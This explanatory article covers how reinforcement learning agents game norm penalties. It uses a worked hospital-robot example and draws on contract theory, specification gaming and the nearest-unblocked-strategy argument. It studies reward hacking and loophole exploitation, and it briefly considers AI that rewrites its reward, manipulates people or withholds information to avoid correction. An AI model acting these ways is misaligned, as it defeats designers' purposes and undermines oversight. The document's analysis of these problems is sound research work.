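# How reinforcement learners satisfy the letter of a norm penalty while defeating its purpose

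## Norm penalties and what it means to game them

A norm penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from a learning agent's reward whenever the agent commits a specified violation. Designers add these penalties because a task reward alone doesn't account for manners or safety. For example, a robot rewarded only for deliveries will learn to take the shortest route, even if people are in the way. An agent *games* a norm penalty when it avoids triggering the penalty but still acts against the norm's purpose or abandons the task the norm was meant to regulate. This is a type of what AI researchers call specification gaming. A similar, older problem exists in law, where the letter of a rule can differ from its spirit.

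### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The standard account, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook, divides the world into the agent, which makes the decisions, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's *state* (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery charge) and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent will choose each available action in each state.

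The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment. For a task with a definite end, such as a game of chess, it is simply

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Some tasks have no natural end, and the sum could then be infinite, so designers usually apply a discount rate γ below 1, which shrinks the weight of a reward with each further step of delay. The aim of training is the policy with the highest expected return.

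One common method is Q-learning. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, gives its update rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The next state is s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Because the estimate for s′ feeds into the estimate for s, value spreads backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it. An action that reduces reward now can therefore end up with a high estimate because of what it makes possible a few steps later. This is enough for an agent to learn a roundabout way past a penalty, without any concept of a rule or a loophole.

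The textbook chapter advises designers to use reward to convey what they want achieved and to let the agent work out how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Norm penalties are hard to reconcile with this advice because most norms concern how a task is done. Yet the same chapter suggests giving a can-collecting robot negative rewards when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. The yell is a sanction, so the negative reward for it is effectively a norm penalty.

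### The penalised reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a test of whether agents can pick up the unwritten norms of a simulated community, write the penalised reward in its usual form:

R = R_task − λω

R_task is the reward for the task. The violation signal ω is 1 when the agent's move was a violation and 0 otherwise. The positive weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each violation. Ignoring discounting, the return over an episode is therefore the task return minus λ times the number of violations.

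Under this scheme, the agent can still physically violate the norm. In NormGym, a wall stops the agent, but the agent can walk into a forbidden seating area and is then sanctioned. The norm affects the agent only by reducing its reward, so if the extra task reward from a violation exceeds λ, the best policy is to violate the norm and accept the penalty. Where ω is 0, the penalty is 0 whatever the value of λ. The designer's choice of λ sets the size of the penalty for a detected violation but doesn't affect which acts count as violations.

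### Norm, letter and purpose

Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can learn a group's hidden rules, similarly describes shared rules that sort behaviour into "OK" and "not OK" and that a group enforces by sanctioning or excluding offenders. Both definitions come from a theory by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, which an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains at length. The theory assumes a group of ordinary maximisers with no innate preference for good conduct. An institution, which may be a court or merely a shared habit, labels certain behaviour as punishable. Group members punish that behaviour, and everyone then avoids what the group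 predictably punishes.

A reinforcement learner fits this assumption better than most people do. But under the theory, agents avoid punished behaviour, which amounts to good conduct only to the extent that the classification is right. According to the essay, growing societies come to need an identifiable body to resolve ambiguities and fill gaps in their classifications. A typical training run has no such body, and the code that produces its violation signal applies the same rules in every episode unless somebody edits it. The person who writes that code often has no full statement of the norm to work from, since Wynn and colleagues note that norms are frequently incompletely articulated.

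The *letter* of a norm is the set of acts or states that the written penalty covers, which are those with ω = 1 in the notation above. Its *purpose*, or spirit, is the conduct or harm that the norm exists to prevent. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traces this distinction through a 1958 exchange between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart held that a rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, even if other cases are doubtful. Fuller asked about a working military truck that patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial, and concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

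Schauer considers the truck an unfortunate example, since a truck on a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, and prefers another of Fuller's cases. A station bans sleeping, evidently to keep people from using it as a home, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is asleep, so the letter of the rule covers a harmless act. In a training run with a fixed violation signal, the rule's wording determines the penalty in every such case. Its purpose can influence the agent only if somebody rewrites the signal or adds another source of guidance.

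Gaming also requires a norm that protects something. The norms in NormGym are deliberately arbitrary, such as a rule about which door to leave by, and the same function defines both the norm and the sanction, so the sanction covers exactly what the norm forbids. An agent may fail to learn such a rule, or may break it, but the rule isn't there to prevent a harm that the agent could still cause while obeying it.

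### Four outcomes

An act can break the letter of a norm, defeat its purpose, do both or do neither. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested how people judge each combination. In one of their rules, a man who wants a clean apartment hangs up a sign that forbids shoes in the house. The last column below gives the estimated share of judgements that the rule was violated, across four such rules and 200 volunteers.

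| Outcome | Inside the letter? | Purpose defeated? | The shoe rule | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | No | No | Clean bare feet | 4% |
| Open violation | Yes | Yes | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Gaming | No | Yes | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Lawful act penalised by mistake | Yes | No | Brand-new shoes | 62% |

The names in the first column suit a learning agent. Struchiner and colleagues call the same combinations off-topic, core, underinclusion and overinclusion. Their volunteers gave the text more weight than the purpose, and most of them would say the muddy-footed guest broke no rule. Calling such conduct gaming therefore means that it defeated the rule's purpose by leaving the floor dirty, not that it broke the rule.

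In open violation, the learner commits the penalised act because the gain exceeds the penalty. The penalty is too low, and a designer can see the violations because each one adds to the count. Gaming leaves the count at zero, as compliance does, so a designer who watches only the penalty total cannot tell them apart. Lawful acts penalised by mistake appear in the count as if they were misconduct. Each mistaken penalty also lowers the return from doing the task the straightforward way, which makes a detour that games the norm comparatively better.

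### Three routes past a penalty

The most direct way to game a penalty is a *near-equivalent act*, an unpenalized act that has much the same effect as a penalized one. Schauer discusses a human case that comes close, the 1889 New York decision *Riggs v. Palmer*. Read literally, the state's statute let anyone named in a will inherit except in cases of fraud, duress or incapacity. Elmer Palmer stood to inherit from his grandfather and killed him. Murder was not among the exceptions, and both the majority and the dissenting judge accepted that a literal reading gave Palmer the property.

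In *norm avoidance*, an agent deliberately brings about an exception to a norm so that the norm no longer applies. The term comes from Alcaraz, whose opening description could cover any loophole, but whose examples and formal definition all involve exceptions. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, dog adoptions rose worldwide, in part because people with dogs could go outside. Alcaraz sees a problem when someone gets a dog in order to escape the rule, but not when they already had one or wanted one anyway. In a game-playing example, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns reward, so the agent gets a higher return by seeking out orange ghosts.

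People often do nothing wrong by using an exception this way if it is genuine, and Alcaraz grants that a law against insincere dog adoption would probably catch sincere dog lovers too. Alcaraz holds artificial agents to a higher standard, arguing that they have no rights it could infringe and should behave ideally as well as permissibly. One can reach the same conclusion without settling what rights machines have, because the designer added the penalty to get a certain effect and didn't get it.

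*Inactivity* means escaping penalties by not doing the task. It fits the fourfold table awkwardly, because an idle agent neither breaks the letter of the norm nor causes the harm the norm is meant to prevent. It still counts as gaming, because a norm about how to make deliveries only makes sense if deliveries get made. This applies only when there is an acceptable way to do the task. If every way of doing it would cause the harm, the norm requires the agent to stay idle.

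### A worked example: the hospital robot

Suppose a robot delivers medicines to a hospital ward at night. It gets 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step, including ringing a bell but not standing at the charging point. To enforce the norm that the robot must not disturb sleeping patients, the designer sets a penalty of 20 for each step on a marked corridor cell. The designer lifts this ban when a call bell rings, because a patient is then awake and waiting, but the robot can also lift it by ringing the bell itself.

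The corridor takes the robot 4 steps, 2 of them on marked cells, for a return of 10 − 4 − 40 = −34. Cutting through a bedroom also takes 4 steps but crosses no marked cell. Ringing the bell and then using the corridor takes 5 steps, and going around the outside of the building takes 12. The table gives the return of each option as the designer amends the rule.

| Option | No norm | Corridor penalty | Bedroom cells marked too | Exception withdrawn |
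|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | −34 | −34 | −34 |
| Through a bedroom | **6** | **6** | −54 | −54 |
| Ring bell, then corridor | 5 | 5 | **5** | −35 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Round outside | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Before the norm existed, the corridor and bedroom routes tied at 6. The penalty makes the bedroom route the better choice, although it is a near-equivalent act and, if anything, worse for the sleepers. The designer then adds a penalty of 20 to each of three bedroom cells, which lowers that route's value to −54. The best policy is now to ring the bell, a form of norm avoidance that may well wake somebody. Ringing earns −1 and delivers nothing, but the corridor trip is worth 6 once the ban has lifted, and Q-learning carries that value back to the bell, giving it a value of −1 + 6 = 5.

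The next patch removes the exception. This stops the robot from profiting from the bell, but a robot that answers a real call now loses 40 for a trip the hospital would welcome, so the patch penalises a lawful act by mistake. On an ordinary night, the robot's best remaining option is to stay put, which scores 0.

The outside route disturbs no one, and the hospital would have chosen it. Its return is −2 at every stage, which is never the highest. If a delivery were worth V instead of 10, the outside route would return V − 12, so it would beat staying put only if V were greater than 12. A larger V would not have helped earlier, because it raises the return of every delivering route by the same amount and leaves the bedroom route 8 ahead of the outside route.

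A heavier penalty would not have helped either. If the designer raises it from 20 to 2,000 at the start, the corridor's return drops from −34 to −3,994 and the bedroom's stays at 6. In general, the corridor returns 6 − 2λ and the bedroom returns 6, so every positive λ leads to the same first choice. An absolute ban on marked cells, which amounts to an unlimited λ, also leads to that choice.

A light penalty leads to open violation instead. With the exception withdrawn, three bedroom cells marked and a penalty λ of only 2 per marked cell, the corridor gives 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, the bedroom 10 − 4 − 6 = 0, and staying put 0, so the robot drives down the corridor and takes the penalty. It does this whenever λ is below 3, and stays put when λ is above 3. No value of λ sends the robot outside while a delivery is worth 10. For the outside route to win, the designer must close both loopholes, make a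 delivery worth more than 12 and set λ above 4, so that the penalty for two marked corridor cells outweighs the 8 extra steps.

*Position* (2025), which argues that deep learning should use constraints in place of fixed penalties, proves a similar result about weights for a small continuous problem. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a set limit. With a penalty weight below 1, sin x rises to its maximum regardless of the limit. With a weight above 1, sin x falls all the way to 0, which makes the objective substantially worse than the limit requires. No weight recovers the answer that the constraint would give. Using a constraint fixes this problem, but not the one in the hospital example, which starts with the designer's choice of which cells to mark.

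### Relation to specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track, so it circled, hitting the same ones, without finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The same holds for the hospital robot, which correctly finds the best policy at every stage.

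Gaming a norm penalty is a special case that is harder to spot. The flipped block and the circling boat earn reward without producing the intended result. The hospital robot does deliver the medicine, at least until the last patch, and earns its 10 points fairly, but it obeys the prohibition without achieving the prohibition's intended effect. A log that shows every delivery made and no violations looks like success, whereas anyone watching the boat can see that it is not racing.

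Alcaraz goes further and treats norm avoidance and reward hacking (the pursuit of an imperfect stand-in for the true reward) as separate phenomena, which may occur together or apart. The separation makes sense for the agents in that thesis, which keep separate value estimates for norms and task reward and put the norms first. It is harder to maintain when the penalty is one term of the reward, as in R_task − λω, because an agent that avoids the norm is then also maximising a reward that its designer got wrong.

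## The view that no list of penalties can be complete

The designer of the hospital robot found each loophole only after the robot had used it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar whose theory of norms appears above, argue that even careful designers should not count on listing every loophole in advance. They treat a reward function as a kind of contract and point out that economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that contracts are rarely complete. They consider faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

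### Complete and incomplete contracts

Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. The two often want different things, so the principal uses payments and penalties to align the agent's interests with their own. The ideal tool would be a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. An *incomplete contract* does not specify the intended behaviour in some circumstances.

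A contract can be incomplete even when it looks complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Read literally, it requires delivery even if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten, though neither party meant that.

Reward functions are incomplete in the same way. The formula R_task − λω returns a number for every move the agent can make, so it has no visible gaps, but ω is 0 in any case the designer didn't consider. A court that hears a dispute over rotten peas can recognise that the parties left something out and supply the missing term, whereas a learner trains on the penalty of 0 it receives.

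People exploit gaps in contracts much as the hospital robot did. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that signs a long-term contract with the coal mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has too many potential impurities to list in the contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn. Hart's other example is private prisons, whose contracts with the government cover food, hygiene, health care and education in some detail but leave much unspecified about the use of force and the quality of staff. A contractor can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards.

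Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner (2008), in *Williamson Meets Hart*, treat this danger as a cost of contracting itself. In their model, a buyer and seller can't be sure they have described an improved product accurately. With some probability, the seller can find a loophole and make a different product that also fits the description.

### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts and match them with reasons for faulty rewards. The last column of the table applies each pair to the hospital robot.

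| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in reward design | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded foresight: nobody can think of every circumstance | Side effects the designer didn't consider | The designer overlooks the route through the bedroom |
| Drafting cost: each further case takes thought and effort | Engineering and design cost | Checking every ward for shortcuts would take weeks |
| Enforcement cost: some terms are expensive to prove in court | Limits on the rewards engineers can successfully deploy | Monitoring every bed all night would cost too much |
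| Unverifiable facts: no enforcer can check them | Learning problems that no known technique solves | No detector can reliably tell whether a noise spoiled someone's sleep |
| Planned completion: the parties expect to renegotiate, or leave the gap to a court | Planned revision of the reward by the designer or a third party | The designer starts with the corridor penalty and watches what happens |
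| Strategic silence: somebody gains by leaving a term out | Information the designer deliberately withholds from the learner | The designer hides quirks of the training ward so that the robot won't rely on them |

The first four are obstacles that the parties would remove if they could, whereas planned completion is a choice. Parties who expect to learn more later may do better to leave a gap than to fill it on poor information. In AI, this raises the question of how much harm a system might do if its designer releases it before that information arrives, as when the hospital's patients lose sleep until the designer finds out about the bedroom.

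Strategic silence is the reason for incomplete contracts that applies least well to reward design. A seller may avoid asking for a clause on late delivery because the request could reveal that delays are likely. A learner doesn't negotiate its reward, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that this reason translates less obviously. They point instead to designers who withhold information on purpose. For example, one method classifies data from a new setting more accurately if the network can't tell which setting its training data came from. They also suggest that a more advanced robot, expecting a human to rewrite its reward, might withhold information to keep the old one.

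This comparison shows that reward designers face the same kinds of obstacles as people who draft contracts, but it doesn't measure how many loopholes a typical reward contains. Bounded foresight and unverifiable facts are probably the most serious obstacles for norm penalties, because a larger budget would reduce the others but may do little about these two.

### The box-moving robot and the vase

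The best-known example of this argument comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot is rewarded for carrying boxes from one side of a room to the other, and it learns to do this in an empty room. When the robot goes into service, a vase of water stands on the path it has learned. Its reward contains no term for vases, so it knocks the vase over. Adding a penalty for breaking vases would protect the vase but not other fragile objects.

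Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then suppose that somebody hires a human worker on the same terms. She is paid per box, her contract doesn't mention vases, and there is no vase in the room when she signs it. When one appears, she walks around it. Suppose delivering a box earns 10 and the detour reduces that by 1. The robot gets 10 by going straight ahead and 9 by going around, so it goes straight ahead. The worker also expects to lose something if she breaks the vase. If she values that loss at 50, going straight ahead leaves her with −40, so she takes the detour.

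The difference comes from *implied terms*, which are obligations that law or custom reads into an agreement that doesn't state them. The employer might charge her for the breakage or fire her, and she might get a bad reputation or feel guilty. Implied terms also protect her, because nobody would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out. Both sides know roughly how courts and other people would settle such questions, so they are willing to sign a contract they know is incomplete.

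Implied terms also change with the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, most people would want the worker to hurry, even if the vase breaks. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, people may want the worker to protect it after all. A fixed vase penalty would be wrong in at least one of these cases. For this reason Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a robot that can predict what a community would disapprove of and count the predicted disapproval as a loss, much as people feel guilt or shame. They consider programming a community's norms into a machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need normative resources from outside the reward for a particular task.

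The 2018 paper reports no experiments, though researchers have since begun to build and test agents that learn norms. The vase example makes a good case that workers rely on information the robot's reward lacks, but it doesn't rule out other remedies, such as a general penalty for side effects. Implied terms don't always work among people either. The coal mine's owner can still supply high-ash coal despite courts, customs and neighbours. An agent that learned to predict sanctions perfectly would also learn which harmful acts go unpunished.

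### Measured and unmeasured tasks

A designer who knows about a gap can make matters worse by enforcing the rest of the norm more strictly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with a model in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. They begin with the American debate over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

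A small version of the model fits the hospital. Suppose a human porter works the night shift. The porter can take care to be quiet in the corridor, where the hospital has a sound meter, and in the bedrooms, where it has none. Let t₁ be the care taken in the corridor and t₂ the care taken in the bedrooms. Before any fines, the porter's satisfaction with the night's work is

U = 6(t₁ + t₂) − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂

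The first term reflects some pride in working quietly. The squared terms make each further unit of care more tiring than the last. The final term makes care in one place more tiring when the porter also takes care in the other.

The hospital now charges a fine of λ for each unit of noise on the corridor meter. Each unit of t₁ prevents one unit of noise and so saves the porter λ. The porter adds care of each kind until another unit is no longer worth the effort:

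6 + λ − t₁ − ½t₂ = 0

6 − t₂ − ½t₁ = 0

The solution is t₁ = 4 + 4λ/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2λ/3. Raising the fine therefore increases care in the corridor and reduces it in the bedrooms.

Suppose a careless porter would make 12 units of noise in the corridor. A unit of care is worth 3 to the hospital in the corridor and 6 in the bedrooms, because people sleep there. The total in the last column adds the porter's satisfaction U to the hospital's benefit. It leaves out the fines, which only move money between them.

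| Fine λ | Corridor care | Bedroom care | Noise on the meter | Benefit to hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 36 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 54 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

With a fine of 6, the meter records no noise, but the porter takes no care in the bedrooms. The hospital gains nothing, and the porter is worse off.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best incentive. When measurement is accurate, it reduces to

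λ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a unit of measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the agent's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. For the porter this ratio is ½, so the best fine is 3 − 6 × ½ = 0. If bedroom care were worth only 3, the best fine would be 1.5, half the value of corridor care. If it were worth 8, the best fine would be −1, meaning the hospital should pay the porter to be a little noisier in the corridor.

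Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. They prove that if the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, and the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a flat fee. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time.

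Under this model, designers have reason to distrust a falling violation count. If the penalty covers only the measurable part of a norm, some of the harm may have moved to the part nobody measures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a fast trip without speeding or crashes but will struggle to reward making room for other drivers. They suggest that the designer may need to weaken the reward for speed to get the car to drive cooperatively.

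Weakening the incentive is less useful advice for a machine than for a porter. The porter takes some care in the bedrooms without payment, so a lower fine restores that care. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this unpaid effort can matter greatly in multitask models. A robot trained from scratch on R_task − λω makes no such effort. If λ falls to 0, the hospital robot becomes indifferent between the corridor and the bedroom, which is little improvement. The advice may suit language models better, since they may have learned considerate habits from human text that a strong penalty elsewhere would weaken.

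Another option, described by Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to restrict an agent's other activities instead of rewarding the desired one. They find that restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure. The hospital could lock the bedroom doors at night so that the robot couldn't go through the bedrooms at any value of λ, but somebody would still have to realise that the bedrooms were a problem.

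### Whether completeness is impossible

None of the reasons in the first table proves that a complete list of penalties is logically impossible. If the hospital robot's world has 100 cells, 5 actions and a bell that is either ringing or not, there are 1,000 combinations, and a patient designer could classify every one. But if the norm also depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, such as which patients are asleep and which doors are open, there are about a trillion. A general rule can cover many of them at once, so the written list may still be short. The designer then has to be sure, as the parties to the pea contract were not, that the rule gives the right answer in cases nobody has examined.

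A complete list is impossible when the penalty code can't distinguish between two situations that the norm treats differently. Suppose the code registers the robot's position but not whether the nearest patient is awake. Penalising the robot beside every bed would penalise some harmless acts, while penalising it beside none would let it disturb sleepers without penalty. More careful drafting won't help until the hospital installs a sensor that detects whether patients are awake.

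An incomplete list may also be good enough. The agent would gain nothing by exploiting some gaps, and it may never find others. How far a designer can rely on this depends on how thoroughly the agent searches, a question that theorems on proxy rewards address.

### The objection that foreseeing payoffs is enough

Economists disagree about why contracts are incomplete. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, writes that some attribute this to bounded rationality and others to deep uncertainty about the future, while the influential theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore originally had no explicit explanation. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, discusses a tension in such theories between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that costs prevent them from writing full contracts. If people can calculate how a gap will affect them, it is unclear why they can't write a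 contract that deals with it.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, proved that under certain conditions, parties who can foresee their possible payoffs don't need to foresee the events that will produce them. They can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later. In a simple case, a buyer will need a good worth v, but nobody yet knows which one. The contract lets the seller name a good when the time comes, and the buyer can either accept it and pay v or reject it and pay nothing. The seller earns money only by naming the right good, so the contract doesn't need to describe it in advance.

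More complicated cases need a procedure that rewards honesty. Hart gives one for the coal mine. Suppose the mine's manager claims a cost of 14 when the true cost is 10, and the power plant knows this.

1. The plant challenges the claim and states a cost of 10. The manager must pay a large fine to a third party.
2. The manager then gets an offer to supply coal at 12, halfway between the two figures.
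3. A manager with a true cost of 14 would lose 2 by supplying and would refuse. This manager gains 2 and accepts, which exposes the lie.
4. The plant collects the fine. If its challenge had been false, the manager would have refused and the plant would have paid a fine of its own.

The manager can work all this out beforehand and so reports the true cost from the start.

Maskin and Tirole's theorem requires the parties to foresee only how good or bad the outcomes might be, but they point out that the standard model of a principal and an agent doesn't meet its conditions. In their example, a worker's widgets come out blue after hard work and red after shirking. Nobody cares about the colour for its own sake, so a later procedure couldn't use the parties' preferences to get them to reveal it. The contract can reward blue widgets only if somebody foresaw that colour would reveal effort. More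 generally, the parties must be able to describe measures of performance in advance. The violation signal ω is a measure of performance, so the theorem does little to spare a designer from having to foresee cases like the bedroom and the bell.

*Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) replied to the objection with a model that gives incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Hart later said the reply depends on three assumptions: both parties are indifferent to risk, they can't involve a third party, and they can always renegotiate. Renegotiation matters because a fine is a poor deterrent if the parties can later agree to cancel it.

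Hart now considers these assumptions strong and is uncomfortable with them, but he gives more weight to the fact that he saw no real contract use such a procedure in the eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their theorem. He concludes that people are not fully rational. Maskin and Tirole had also suggested that economists respond to their theorem by adopting a weaker form of rationality. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin acknowledges that being unable to describe events can matter when the theorem's conditions fail. Bounded foresight therefore remains a respectable explanation for incomplete contracts, though economists have no agreed theory of it.

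### Whether a reward is really a contract

An employee has interests before the job begins and bargains over the terms, whereas a designer chooses a learning agent's objective. If the agent pursues only that objective, the theory of conflicting interests may seem irrelevant.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection themselves and answer that the machine's goal is the reward as written, which can differ from what the designer wants. Once training starts on a faulty reward, machine and designer are in effect playing a game in which each can do well at the other's expense. They call such a machine *weakly strategic*, a term that doesn't require any intent to deceive. A *strongly strategic* system would go further by rewriting its reward, altering its hardware or manipulating people. In 2018 they considered the implications of such systems more speculative.

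The answer works for loopholes. The hospital robot takes the bedroom route because that route has the highest return, and would take it whether or not anyone had bargained with it. The designer also has one advantage over an employer, because a designer can normally change a reward without the agent's consent. The power plant, by contrast, has to pay the mine to switch to cleaner coal.

The disanalogy is a bigger problem for the proposed remedy. Implied terms influence the worker because she cares about her income, her reputation and her conscience, all of which exist outside the contract. A learner that maximises R_task − λω has no incentives outside that objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that externally imposed penalties seem difficult to transfer to AI, which is why they want designers to build an equivalent of guilt into the machine. That equivalent would be another part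 of the objective that the designer would have to get right.

They also consider an economic remedy for incomplete contracts: selling the business to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences. The equivalent for an AI system would be a reward that reflects the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs for a social network might gain reward as the network grows and lose some for bad publicity. An offensive tag would then lower the system's reward even if no penalty covered it, though a harmful tag that attracted no publicity would not.

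### Extension to language models

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, apply the argument to large language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They treat the developer or user as the principal and the model as the agent. The contract is a pair (a, r), where a is the model's action and r(x, y) is the reward for giving output y in response to prompt x.

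In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, nobody writes r by hand. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices using the formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, for example, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer no longer has to think of every violation. But the reward model also scores kinds of answers that nobody compared, and those scores may be wrong.

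Stanczak and colleagues argue that this contract is bound to be incomplete, because there are too many possible outputs to cover and human values are hard to express as a reward. Even a rule against "harmful bias" is underspecified, since what both words mean depends on context. In one of their examples, a model that loses reward for hate speech may still convey harmful biases subtly, which resembles a near-equivalent act. In another, a model trained to be helpful learns to write long answers because they score well, whether or not they help.

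The proposed remedies draw on society. Models could learn local customs, so they don't recommend a bar where alcohol is prohibited. Developers could borrow methods from welfare economics for combining the preferences of different groups. They could also use constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short set of written principles. This method comes closest to the implied terms of a contract, because a principle such as avoiding harm can apply to cases that no specific penalty covers. The model still has to interpret the principle correctly.

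The paper is a position piece that has no experiments and omits technical details by design. Its contract language is sometimes strained, as when it describes a model that fails to learn the desired behaviour as implicitly rejecting the contract. The simpler explanation is that training failed.

Stanczak and colleagues also warn against taking the comparison too literally, because developers who see alignment as a contract to be completed may assume that they are the right people to complete it. Stanczak and colleagues would rather treat underspecified objectives as an opportunity for the people affected to help decide what models should do. That could give a norm a more legitimate purpose, but it wouldn't by itself close a loophole. If patients voted on what counts as a disturbance, somebody would still have to turn the result into a training signal for the robot.

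## The view that a strong optimiser finds whatever the list omits

A gap in a list of penalties does harm only if an agent exploits it. Some AI safety researchers argue that a capable agent probably will, because the search that led it to the penalised behaviour continues after the designer adds the penalty. This view goes beyond the argument from contracts, which explains only why lists have gaps. Support for the view comes from informal arguments, two sets of theorems and some simulations.

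### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When a designer penalises an agent's best option, the agent moves to its next-best option, which is often the most similar one that escapes the penalty. Similar acts tend to have similar results, so whatever made the blocked option attractive probably makes similar options attractive too. For example, if a robot gets more reward for driving faster but loses reward above 2 metres per second, it will drive at exactly 2.

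Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system whose goal is human happiness. If its designers forbid it from giving people heroin, it is likely to find another drug or trick with much the same effect. Each fix may seem to work until the system becomes capable of something new, and then the problem returns.

Something similar happened with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rule for 1982, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

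Yudkowsky expects the problem when three conditions hold. The agent must choose actions by their consequences, so that when one route to a result is blocked, it looks for another. The domain must be rich enough that a designer can't correctly describe every act similar to the forbidden one. The agent must also lack an exact test of what the designer wants.

Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a designer who penalises playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is strategically equivalent to it. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but a chess program has an exact test of winning, so its designers don't have to keep patching its definition of a good position. The hospital robot has no exact test for whether it has disturbed a patient.

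Ordinary language can hide how rich a domain is. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. People can ask for a meal with nothing poisonous in it without describing that boundary, but anyone writing a penalty list has to specify it correctly.

Workarounds tend to resemble the forbidden act, but not always. The hospital robot's bedroom detour resembled the corridor trip, but ringing the bell looks nothing like either. A designer who checked only close variants of the forbidden act would have missed the bell.

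### Lists of permitted conduct

Yudkowsky would rather have an agent choose from strategies that its designers have approved than from everything they haven't forbidden. An act the designers overlooked would then be unavailable to the agent, whereas a list of forbidden acts would leave it available. If the hospital approved only the outside route and standing at the charging point, the robot could not use the bedroom or the bell, even if nobody had thought of them. It would still stay at the charging point, because taking the outside route earns less reward.

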